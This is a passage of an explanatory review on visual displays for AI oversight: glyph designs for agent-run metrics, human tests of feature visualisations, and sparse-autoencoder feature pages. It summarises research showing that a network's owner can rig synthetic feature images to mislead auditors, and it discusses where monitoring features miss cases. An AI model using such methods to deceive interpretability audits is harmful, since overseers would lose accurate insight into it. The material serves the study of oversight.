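Suppose a reviewer describes one run of an agent by five measurements, each scaled from 0 to 10: steps 8, files edited 8, files deleted 2, failed commands 2 and web requests 2. Both the star and whisker glyphs show them in this order on axes 72 degrees apart. The star has one broad wedge because its two long spokes are adjacent. The whisker glyph has two adjacent long lines and three short ones.

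If the designer moves deletions between steps and edits, the star has two separate points with a notch between them. Its area changes too. For spokes of length r₁ to r₅,

area = ½ × sin 72° × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁)

The sum in brackets is 64 + 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 104 in the first order and 16 + 16 + 16 + 4 + 16 = 68 in the second. Changing the order therefore reduces the area from about 49 to about 32, although the run is the same. The whisker glyph also looks different when the order changes, but its lines add up to 22 in both orders, and it has no area for the reader to misjudge.

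All the glyphs in a display therefore need the same axis order, and the designer should choose it deliberately. *The Influence of Contour on Similarity Perception of Star Glyphs* (Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment by Klippel and colleagues in which people sorted star glyphs into groups. Changing the axis order changed how people interpreted the items, and conspicuous features such as spikes had a strong influence. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues discuss a study by Miller and colleagues that favours axis orders that produce a distinctive spike, though the best order depends on the task. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues did not follow this advice in their own displays of 100 glyphs, because an order that makes some measurements stand out as spikes can make others harder to see.

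For agent runs, it would make sense to put the most worrying measurement between two that are usually low. A run with many deletions would then show a single spike. If deletions were placed next to "files edited", which is usually high, the same value would only widen an existing wedge.

### Whether an outline helps

Fuchs and colleagues expected outlines to help, because psychologists had found that people search for and recognise closed shapes more easily than open ones. Their first experiment tested this with 12 people who worked in or studied visualisation and 12 novices. Each screen showed a three-by-three grid of glyphs, and participants had to pick the one whose values were closest to those of the central glyph, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The glyphs had three or ten measurements and were drawn as spokes only, spokes with an outline, or an outline only.

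Some of the wrong options looked like the central glyph. One kind moved each of its values to the next axis. In the agent run above, this would move the high values from steps and edits to edits and deletions. The star would have the same outline, turned by 72 degrees, but it would represent a run that deleted far more files. Another kind reduced every value by 1, which made a slightly smaller star of much the same shape.

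People chose correctly 77 per cent of the time with three measurements and 41 per cent with ten, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Over all conditions, they were right 63 per cent of the time with spokes only, 61.5 with spokes and an outline, and 51.6 with the outline alone, which was significantly worse than the other two. Removing the outline from the spokes made a significant difference only to experts reading ten measurements. They were right 66.7 per cent of the time with spokes only, 41.7 with spokes and an outline, and 25 with the outline alone. Each of these figures comes from 48 answers, so the first two differ by 12 answers. Novices were right 39.6 per cent of the time with spokes only, and the design made no significant difference to them. Trials took about 11 seconds with three measurements and 18 with ten, and the designs did not differ significantly in speed.

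In the second experiment, Fuchs and colleagues tested what people take similarity to mean by asking online workers to pick the most similar glyph, without telling them that the glyphs represented data. The options were two glyphs close in value, two rotated copies, two scaled copies and two random glyphs. The results cover the 36 of 62 workers who passed three very easy checks. They chose a glyph close in value 61.8 per cent of the time when the glyphs had only spokes, and 36.5 per cent when the glyphs also had an outline. For unfilled glyphs with ten measurements, the figures were 62.5 and 15.3 per cent. Filling the outline with colour did not significantly change how often people chose by value.

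In the third experiment, 12 other experts compared glyphs that each showed ten measurements. Some of the glyphs had tick marks on the spokes or three grid circles behind them.

| Design | No marks | Tick marks | Grid circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokes only | 60.4% right, 21.7 s | 45.8%, 26.1 s | 68.8%, 24.8 s |
| Spokes with outline | 33.3% right, 17.9 s | 50.0%, 22.0 s | 50.0%, 21.5 s |

Without marks, the outline again reduced accuracy significantly. Grid circles raised average accuracy for both designs, but neither these gains nor the differences in time were statistically significant.

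None of the 11 experts who completed a questionnaire preferred bare spokes, and most rated them difficult to use. Five preferred the outline with grid circles, and three preferred the plain outline. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that outlines gave people unjustified confidence. This is plausible, but they didn't collect a confidence rating for each answer, so we don't know how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. A team that chose its glyph by asking users would probably have picked an outlined star.

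Earlier studies offer some indirect support for keeping the spokes. Fuchs and colleagues reviewed 64 papers, including five that compared radial glyphs with cartoon faces, whose features encode the values, on tasks involving the whole glyph. People did better with the faces in all three studies where the radial glyph was only an outline, and worse with them in both studies where it had spokes.

How bad an outline is also depends on what should count as similar. The version of the agent run with every value reduced by 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, so a reviewer who cares about the mix of actions and not their number could quite reasonably choose it. Choosing the rotated version is harder to justify, because its cosine similarity is only 0.74 and the reviewer needs to notice its extra deletions.

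### Filled stars, bare spokes and parallel coordinates

A later experiment, reported in *Kiviat Defense* (Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues, 2023), appears to contradict these results. It tested filled stars, also called Kiviat diagrams, with more items on the screen. Forty volunteers saw data on 16 or 36 cancer patients, each described by seven measurements, and picked the three most similar to a given patient. The study compared filled stars with bare spokes and with parallel coordinates, a single chart in which each measurement is a vertical axis and each patient is a line that crosses all the axes, so the lines overlap.

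The researchers ranked the other patients by computed similarity to the target and scored each answer by the ranks of the three chosen:

error = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − 6) / 3

Choosing the three most similar patients gives an error of 0, and choosing those ranked 1, 4 and 7 gives 2. The last row of the table shows the average error for random choices.

| Display | Error, 16 items | Error, 36 items | Time, 16 items | Time, 36 items |
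|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled stars | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54 s | 48 s |
| Filled stars with colour cue | 2.3 | 4.0 | 40 s | 37 s |
| Bare spokes | 2.6 | 6.2 | 47 s | 50 s |
| Parallel coordinates | 4.0 | 10.8 | 71 s | 58 s |
| Parallel coordinates with colour cue | 4.1 | 8.5 | 46 s | 46 s |
| Random choice | 6 | 16 | | |

Filled stars and bare spokes were both significantly more accurate than uncoloured parallel coordinates, with 16 items and with 36. Mantovani and colleagues conclude that most displays got worse as the number of items grew, but this is partly a result of the scoring. An answer can be wrong by more ranks when there are 36 items, so even random choices have a larger error. As a share of the error from random choice, the error with filled stars fell from 42 per cent with 16 items to 31 per cent with 36, while the error with parallel coordinates stayed at about two thirds. Everyone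 did the 16-item trials first, so practice may have helped with the larger displays.

The uncoloured filled stars did not differ significantly from bare spokes at either size. With 36 items they did better by 1.2 ranks, which may be a real difference, but each person did only one trial per display at each size, too few to establish it. The coloured stars had the clearest advantage, but the comparison was unfair because their colour encoded the computed similarity to the target. This nearly gave away the answer, even though nobody told participants what the colour meant. If a designer has already computed that similarity, sorting the items by it would be simpler.

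Mantovani and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Fuchs and colleagues to the earlier experiment's use of ten measurements, which make a star's shape harder to recognise, and a small grid, where every option was near the target. The scoring could also have mattered, because Mantovani and colleagues used cosine similarity, which favours answers based on shape. But the displays ranked in the same order when they rescored the answers by Euclidean distance. The two studies are compatible if an outline does little harm with seven measurements and more with ten, but no experiment has tested this by varying the number in small steps.

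The later study did not measure confidence either, but 23 of its 40 participants commented afterwards that parallel coordinates were the hardest display. In this case, participants' opinions matched their performance.

### Glyphs placed on a map

Both of these experiments arranged the glyphs in a grid. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues tested glyphs positioned by UMAP, as they would be on a map of model activations or agent runs. They recruited 912 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for five tasks and drew the pictures from 608 public US government data sets. Each picture showed 100 glyphs, each 40 pixels across, on a canvas of 800 by 800 pixels. Each participant saw both flower and star glyphs, but always with the same number of measurements per glyph.

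**Estimating an average.** In the first experiment, 294 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the average of one measurement over a highlighted region. The median error was 17.3 points with three measurements per glyph, 16.7 with five and 18.6 with seven. It rose to 21.9 with nine, 21.4 with eleven and 22.5 with thirteen. Flower and star glyphs did not differ significantly. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues treat seven measurements as a practical threshold and used no more than that in the later experiments.

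These errors are large. If the true averages were spread evenly between 0 and 100, a person who ignored the picture and always answered 50 would have a median error of 25. Real data are seldom spread evenly, so the right baseline could be higher or lower, and the study did not include one. The results show that extra measurements make estimates worse, but not how much information people got from the glyphs.

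**Counting clusters.** The second experiment tested whether glyphs make the map itself harder to read. People counted between one and five clusters of flowers, stars or plain dots. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three, though the median answer took about 4.8 seconds with either glyph and 4.2 with dots. With seven measurements, people were more accurate with flowers (35 per cent) than with dots (25 per cent).

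Van Onzenoodt and colleagues conclude that glyphs do not interfere with reading positions. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because people did badly with everything, including dots. Median accuracy was between 30 and 45 per cent, depending on the number of measurements, and guessing would give 20 per cent, so there was little room for glyphs to lower accuracy further.

Van Onzenoodt and colleagues used DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together, to set the correct number of clusters. The result depends on settings that they chose after trying them out among themselves. They recruited 166 people and excluded from the analysis 39 who did no better than chance. They suspect that many of the 39 had a different idea of a cluster, since two neighbouring clumps can reasonably count as one or two. If so, the exclusions removed people who disagreed with the algorithm,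 as well as any who weren't trying, and made the remaining participants look more accurate than people in general.

**Finding patterns in the glyphs.** The third experiment had three tasks that people could not solve from the glyphs' positions alone. In the outlier task, 123 people clicked on the glyph that differed most from the others in a highlighted region. In the subcluster task, 138 people said whether the glyphs on a map split into groups by shape. In the correlation task, 108 people said whether two measurements rose and fell together within a region. The table gives median accuracy.

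| Task | Flowers | Stars | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the outlier | 83% | 73% | 5 to 10% |
| Subclusters, three measurements | 63% | 72% | 50% |
| Subclusters, five measurements | 78% | 74% | 50% |
| Subclusters, seven measurements | 84% | 78% | 50% |
| Recognise a strong correlation | 71% | 67% | 50% |
| Recognise that there is no correlation | 45% (both glyphs together) | | 50% |

The study's strongest result is for outliers, where flowers were significantly better than stars and both were far above guessing. Flowers probably did better because each petal, like a spoke, is a separate mark, so one high value remains visible. In a star, a single high value between low ones produces only a thin sliver. The median response took about 0.8 seconds with either glyph. That is very short for finding a glyph, clicking on it and pressing a button to confirm, so the recorded time may not cover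 the whole response.

For subclusters, stars were significantly better than flowers with three measurements, and flowers were significantly better with seven. The difference with five was not significant. Stars were faster overall, with median times of about 4 seconds across the different numbers of measurements.

People were more accurate in the outlier and subcluster tasks with five or seven measurements than with three, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that more measurements create stronger visual patterns. The questions may also have become easier, because the software recalculated the outliers and groups for each number of measurements. People with seven measurements were therefore not looking for the same outliers as people with three.

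The last two rows of the table show that people said "correlation" in about 67 per cent of the cases where there was a strong one, but also in about 55 per cent of the cases where there was none. Treating these medians as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of roughly 0.43 − 0.11, or 0.3. The glyphs therefore helped very little, and most of the apparent success came from a tendency to answer yes. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues also reject their hypothesis that glyphs support this task.

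The answer key for the subcluster task is again a problem, because DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, decided whether the glyphs themselves formed groups. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues did try to keep people from solving the task from the glyphs' positions. They first tried every setting of DBSCAN on the positions, but some combination found clusters in every data set. They then asked online participants to rank plain dot maps by how clustered they looked, but the participants disagreed too much to produce a stable ranking. Finally, two experts removed the maps with visible clusters, which makes it less likely that people solved the task from the positions.

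For outliers, the answer key came from the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an item is with how isolated its neighbours are. People's high agreement with it is reassuring, because they were very unlikely to match it by chance. But they knew that the region contained an outlier and had only 10 to 20 glyphs to inspect. The experiment did not measure how often readers would see outliers in a region that has none.

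The positions also came from the same measurements that the glyphs displayed, so neighbouring glyphs tended to look alike, which probably made an outlier easier to spot. On a map of an AI model, the positions might come from hundreds of activations while the glyphs show five measurements of behaviour. Neighbours could then legitimately look quite different, and an outlier would stand out less. The study did not measure readers' confidence, so it cannot show whether they would notice when a map had become too confusing to trust.

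### Making the ordinary look ordinary

An outlier is easier to see if all the normal items have the same simple shape. This is the idea of the Z-Glyph, which Cao and colleagues designed as a variant of star-like glyphs for finding outliers. It rescales each measurement so that a typical item becomes a regular shape, such as a circle, and unusual values appear as bulges or dents. The standard rescaling is the z-score:

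z = (value − average) / standard deviation

Suppose runs delete 1 file on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one run deletes 3. On an ordinary star with a scale from 0 to 10, that run's spoke for deleted files has length 3 instead of the average 1, which is easy to overlook next to spokes of length 8. After rescaling by standard deviation, the same spoke sticks out far beyond the circle because its value is 4 standard deviations above average.

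The rescaling has two weaknesses for oversight. If many of the runs used to set the average share a fault, other runs with that fault will look closer to a circle. The rescaling also treats each measurement separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. A run's step and edit counts might each be normal, but with far more edits than usual for so few steps, and its glyph would still be close to a circle.

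### Keeping small glyphs distinguishable

Glyphs in a large collection have to be small. In the maps by van Onzenoodt and colleagues, 100 glyphs cover up to about 20 per cent of the canvas. A thousand glyphs of the same size would need almost twice the area of the canvas. For all thousand to cover only 20 per cent, each would have to shrink from 40 pixels across to about 13. At that size readers may no longer see a short spoke or a small tick.

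Error-correcting codes suggest one way to design for such losses. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. If every pair of valid codes differs in at least two positions, a single error produces an invalid code, so the receiver can detect it. If every pair differs in at least three, the receiver can also correct the error, because the intended code is still the nearest valid one.

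The same reasoning works for symbols. Suppose a glyph has to show which of four things happened in a run, and it can be a circle or a square, solid or hollow, with or without a tick. These four symbols differ from one another in two features each:

| Event | Shape | Fill | Tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | Circle | Hollow | No |
| Stopped early | Circle | Solid | Yes |
| Asked for permission | Square | Hollow | Yes |
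| Deleted files | Square | Solid | No |

If a reader misses the tick on "stopped early", they see a solid circle without a tick, which isn't in the legend, so they know to zoom in. Shape and fill alone would still give four symbols, but mistaking a square for a circle would turn "deleted files" into "stopped early" without any warning. Detecting such mistakes therefore takes an extra feature. If any two symbols had to differ in three features, there would be room for only two symbols with these features.

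People see some features more easily than others, but a simple count of the differences between two glyphs weights every feature equally. A quasi-Hamming distance estimates how different the glyphs look by giving more weight to features that people reliably distinguish. If the tick almost disappears at 13 pixels, it should count for much less than the shape, and the four symbols above are easier to confuse than they seem. The designer can estimate the weights with a same/different test, using the real size, screen and background.

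The method suits categories better than exact measurements. A star's spokes can have any length, so some pairs of stars will always look almost the same. Rounding each measurement to low, medium or high would make the stars more distinct but would hide smaller differences. Encoding one fact in several features at once may also help, as it improved performance in a study of face glyphs cited in the review by Fuchs and colleagues.

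### Which glyph for which task

Line glyphs are the best supported choice for looking up a value. The review by Fuchs and colleagues describes an experiment in which they were the most accurate design for this task. Increasing the data points in each glyph from 24 to 96 did not reduce their performance, but star glyphs became significantly worse. Bar charts need a shared baseline. They outperformed outline stars in a lookup study where they had one, but did worse in two studies where they didn't. Circular layouts have an advantage when people need to find where a value lies rather than how large it is. People located a point in time more accurately on a circular glyph, and some said it reminded them of a clock. If the exact number matters, the display should print it, since people reading petals and stars on a map were typically off by 17 points or more.

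**Finding a match.** Bare spokes suit glyphs with about ten measurements, though users will probably complain about them. With seven or fewer, filled stars are also reasonable. The glyphs should sit side by side rather than being overlaid as lines in one chart. When people need to compare the amounts of each measurement, a short training session should include rotated and scaled look-alikes, because outlines encourage people to mistake these for matches.

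Flowers are better than filled stars for finding an outlier, at least with three to seven measurements and a region of 10 to 20 items. These experiments did not compare flowers with bare spokes for this task, so it is unclear which of those two is better. Rescaling to a common normal shape is worth trying when there is a trustworthy set of normal runs. A computed outlier score can be used to list the most isolated items first, and the reviewer can then use the glyphs to see which measurements made them unusual.

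People can't take in hundreds of glyphs at a glance. In all seven studies in the review that varied the number of glyphs, performance fell as the number rose. In the studies that used faces as glyphs, search slowed in a way that suggests people were checking them one by one. In another study from the review, people searched less successfully when a projection made glyphs overlap, and did best when the software moved each glyph to a free grid cell near its original position. Differences in colour between neighbouring glyphs also interfered with people's judgements of height, so colour is best used sparingly. A reviewer with a thousand agent runs would do better to filter them by a computed score first, then look at a few dozen glyphs in a grid. They would also need to test the filter by checking a random sample of the runs it removed.

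## Working out what a unit or feature responds to

Unlike the measurements in a glyph, which a designer has given names such as "files deleted", the numbers inside a neural network have no names. To find out what a unit's activation stands for, people look at a page of inputs that raise it and guess what those inputs have in common. An experimenter can easily test the guess by running new inputs through the network and seeing how the unit responds.

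People have taken such tests for units in image networks, all of them several years old. The work on language models is more recent, but the studies described here did not score people on how well they predicted what a feature would do.

### Synthetic images and real examples

A synthetic image, or feature visualisation, starts as random noise. Software works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation a(x), changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times:

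x ← x + η × ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) lists the effect of each pixel and η sets the size of the step. This method alone tends to produce noisy patterns, so researchers add rules that make the result look more like a picture. The image the reader sees therefore depends partly on those rules.

The simpler display shows the photographs from a large collection that activate the unit most. They are easy to recognise, but they also include things the unit doesn't respond to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show dogs' faces, because the two usually appear together. Supporters of synthetic images expected them to separate eyes from faces, since a generated image doesn't need to include a whole face if an eye is enough to activate the unit.

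### A prediction trial, step by step

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared the two displays using GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. A unit in this experiment was a channel, which looks for the same pattern all over the picture, and its activation was the average over all positions. Each trial was a forward simulation of one unit:

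1. Software ranks a set of photographs by how strongly they activate the unit.
2. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs.
3. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from near the top of the ranking and one from near the bottom.
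4. The participant picks the one that they expect to activate the unit strongly, by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beside it to show how confident they are.
5. The participant learns which answer was right.

People chose correctly 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (the ± is two standard errors). Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they chose correctly, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and said much more often that they were very confident. The speed and confidence results leave out wrong answers, so they don't show whether photographs also made people more confident in those.

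Only ten people took part in this experiment, but a second one with 23 people gave the same main result. In the second experiment, accuracy fell to 65 ± 5 per cent for synthetic images and 73 ± 4 per cent for photographs when participants had only one strongly activating image for reference. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people, and units researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones. A moderate difference in either case could have gone undetected in samples this small.

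Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to estimate the most that these displays can offer. Reference photographs also had an advantage because the two new images were photographs too, so a participant could match colours or scenery without forming any idea of what the unit detects. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that matches images in this way, choosing whichever new image is most similar to one of the references. Its score was often close to perfect.

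### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

The experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* made matching much less useful. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If synthetic images show what causes a unit to respond, they should help a great deal with this task.

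There were 50 sets of answers from crowdworkers for each of five conditions, and each set had 18 scored trials.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic images, but its results section gives 67. Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but the kinds did not differ significantly from one another. Synthetic images did not show the expected advantage, nor did photographs show the ten-point advantage they had in the earlier task. The photographs' earlier advantage may have come largely from matching, which helps little when both options are copies of the same picture.

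People did better than guessing even without references because the photograph contains clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is least hidden would have scored about 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy that leaves the higher-contrast part of the picture visible. The displays therefore added only about four points to what someone could score while ignoring the unit. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this small gain, because the two researchers who designed the task did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers.

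Some of the difficulty came from the questions themselves. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the unit, but in some trials the difference was small. The patches were also squares of a fixed size, which can't neatly cover an eye and leave the rest of the face visible. People predicted a few units well, but for most they were at or just above chance.

### Larger networks and milder images

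*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger and more accurate networks have clearer units. It repeated the easier task, with two different photographs, on nine image networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some had learned from about 1 million pictures and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 passed the quality checks.

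With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs wherever both were tested. Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, but photographs still helped much more.

The score of 80 per cent was for new images from the very top of a unit's activations. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new images from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. The change in the new images was small, since a photograph at the 99th percentile in a collection of a million still activates the unit more strongly than 990,000 others. With photographs as references, accuracy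 fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

Someone can do well on extreme images without understanding the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for a picture with a dog, 3 for one with grass and 7 for one with both. The top photographs all show dogs on grass (7), and the bottom ones show neither (0). One reader concludes that the unit detects dogs, and another that it detects grass. Both will always correctly pick a 7 over a 0. But if they have to choose between a dog on a sofa (4) and an empty lawn (3), the second reader will be wrong, and the first will be right without knowing that the unit also responds to grass. If traffic lights also produce an activation of 5, neither reader will find out, because no picture of one is among the top nine.

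Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the units people predicted best on extreme images were not necessarily those they predicted best on milder images. Accuracy on the easier, extreme images is therefore not a good way to identify the units that people understand.

The more recent odd-one-out study of SemanticLens by Dreyer and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also used only the most strongly activating image patches.

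### When a synthetic image is misleading

In all these experiments the synthetic images came from ordinary networks. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone who controls a network can make its synthetic images show almost anything. The researchers added a few units to GoogLeNet, including a detector that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during optimisation. One altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during optimisation it responds to doughnuts, so its synthetic image shows a doughnut. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An auditor who relied on the synthetic images would be misled about the network.

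Unaltered networks have a milder version of this problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's activations for a synthetic image of, say, a cat with its activations for photographs of cats. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0. They activate the final "cat" unit, but mostly through different intermediate activations from those that photographs of cats produce.

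Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from extreme images alone. Suppose that a unit's activation ranges from m to M. Someone who always predicts the midpoint is never wrong by more than

(M − m) / 2

If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, always predicting 5 is off by at most 5. The proof shows that no method of interpreting the most and least activating images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same most and least activating images for which the method's prediction is off by at least that much.

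The proof is consistent with the 82 per cent that people scored with synthetic images, because it concerns the worst case among all possible networks, whereas the experiments measured average success on a few real ones. Those networks are evidently regular enough for an extreme image to be a useful clue. Three of the researchers worked on both papers, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images give people some information. They recommend using synthetic images together with real examples to explore a network and form ideas, but not to confirm those ideas. They also warn against using synthetic images to audit a model someone else trained. Real examples are safer in some ways, but they cite work showing that these can be manipulated too.

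### The page for a language-model feature

For language models, the usual display is a page about one feature of a sparse autoencoder. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a recent tool of this kind for models that sort texts into categories. The paper's main example is a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. At the chosen layer, the model produces 768 activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder represents these using 6,144 features, of which only 8 are active for any one token.

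A feature's page has four parts. The first is a list of short excerpts that activate the feature, with a coloured line under each word to show how strongly the feature activates on it. A box below the list lets the reader type a new text and see whether the feature activates. A table counts how the model classified the articles that contain the feature, compared with their true categories. The last part, a chart, shows how the model's predictions change as the feature's activation rises.

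SAEfarer ranks the features because 6,144 pages are too many to read. A user investigating why the model labels some science articles as business, for example, can ask for features that are often active when it makes that mistake. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model mislabels 50 of them in this way, the feature's score is 25 per cent. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, so the feature may not cause the mistake.

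By default the page shows the excerpts with the highest activations, which can make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature's top excerpts were all about nuclear weapons, but at lower activations it also responded to troops, threats and military operations, which suggests that it responds to international conflict in general. Another feature seemed to detect the Space Shuttle, but at lower activations it also responded to "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues consider low activations noisier and less important, so a feature doesn't have to be equally clear at every strength, but readers should still know when a label fits only the highest activations.

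Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability tried SAEfarer in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and practice questions, they spent 30 minutes exploring the news model and looking for features connected with its predictions and errors. They then completed a questionnaire and an interview. They gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", and generally found the rankings helpful.

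They also found problems that affect how well anyone can read the page. Some excerpts were too short to show what the feature responded to. When a feature was linked to many errors, participants sometimes thought the model's answer looked reasonable but couldn't tell from the excerpt whether the model or the official label was wrong. Copying an excerpt into the test box did not always reproduce the activation, because the rest of the article had influenced the original activation. Some participants also doubted the quality of the autoencoder.

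Kerrigan and colleagues used the practice questions to check that people could work the tool and interpret its charts, but they reported no accuracy score. The study is useful for improving a feature page, but it doesn't measure how often people who read the page reach the right conclusion about the feature. The researchers acknowledge that users need better ways to check their understanding.

### Similar texts that fail to activate a feature

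Even a list of examples that includes low activations contains only texts that activated the feature, so it doesn't show what the feature misses. Suppose an overseer wants to use a "harmful request" feature as an alarm, and it activates on 30 of 100 harmful requests and on nothing else. Every example on its page is then a harmful request, so the feature looks perfect, but it misses the other 70 requests, for a hit rate of 0.30.

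Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this is. For each feature they collected 15 excerpts that activate it and asked a language model to write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They studied features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, using an autoencoder with about a million features.

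Of the features tested, 1,347 had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Among these, 82 (about 6 per cent) activated on no more than half of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that activates on 70 per cent of similar texts would score five or fewer out of ten about 15 per cent of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23, because the probability of such a feature scoring two or fewer is below 1 in 500. The results also leave out about four fifths of the features that Tian and colleagues sampled, because these were too rare or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The proportion among all features could be quite different.

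The new texts might have been bad imitations of the original examples, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the examples without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, people judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. The figure was 83 per cent indistinguishable for texts that had activated the feature. People could also recognise poor matches, rating all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

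These people rated similarity rather than predicting activations, but anyone who thinks a text is indistinguishable from the examples would presumably expect it to activate the feature, and none of the 62 texts did. Reading more carefully wouldn't help, because the page lacks the information they would need.

One known reason a feature can fail to activate on relevant text is that it overlaps with another feature. If an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, a text about algebra may activate only the algebra feature. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get more features, so the pages describing a larger autoencoder's features may be more specific, but the features may be less reliable for detecting what those pages describe.

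### Explanations written by a model

A newer display replaces the examples with a written explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector h into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training makes the squared distance between the two as small as possible:

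loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The trained systems score 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means a perfect copy. The text therefore contains a lot of information about the activations, but the loss doesn't measure whether each statement is true.

Some of the statements are false. For example, when the model was reading about a historical dynasty, an explanation might wrongly state that the text mentioned a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for neighbouring words. They treat the explanations as leads to check by other methods. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had misidentified the users as native Russian speakers. This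 led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

A test of this display should therefore have people predict something about the model or its input that the experimenter can check, rather than only asking them whether they understood the explanation.

### Using a program in place of readers

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. A sparse autoencoder can have a million features, so researchers often have a program judge instead of people.

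Klindt and colleagues checked their image-matching program against people's answers in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The program was a rough substitute for people in early layers of one network, where it predicted their choices with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5). It was less accurate for later layers, where units tend to respond to objects instead of colours and textures, so Klindt and colleagues limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

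For language models, the judge is usually another language model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compared autoencoder designs by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate the coherence of features from 1 to 5. The two judges ordered the features in much the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This agreement is not evidence that people would read the features' pages correctly, because both judges see the same information and misleading examples can mislead both. If a feature's ten examples look coherent but it does not respond to 80 per cent of similar texts, both judges may well give it a 5.

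A better automated test has one language model describe the feature from its examples and another use the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The predictions are then checked against the feature's actual activations. Tian and colleagues used interpretability scores from a test of this type, but 82 features with high scores still had poor sensitivity. A good score also shows only that the description was informative enough for a language model, which may respond to different things than a person would.

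Before using a program in place of readers, a researcher should give both the same questions and check whether the program makes mistakes where people do. Simple agreement can be deceptive. Suppose that people and the program each get 85 per cent of two-choice questions right, but that their mistakes are unrelated. They will still agree on

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

or about 75 per cent of the questions, even though the program gives no clue as to which questions people find hard. The check also needs repeating when the page changes, because a new layout can confuse people without affecting a program that reads only the text.

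### Testing a feature page

Suppose a team has built a page for a feature that responds strongly to "I deleted the backup" and wants to use the feature to find agents that delete things.

1. **Set texts aside before building the page.** Divide the collection at random, take the page's examples from one half and the test from the other. Remove near-copies, or readers can succeed by recognising them.

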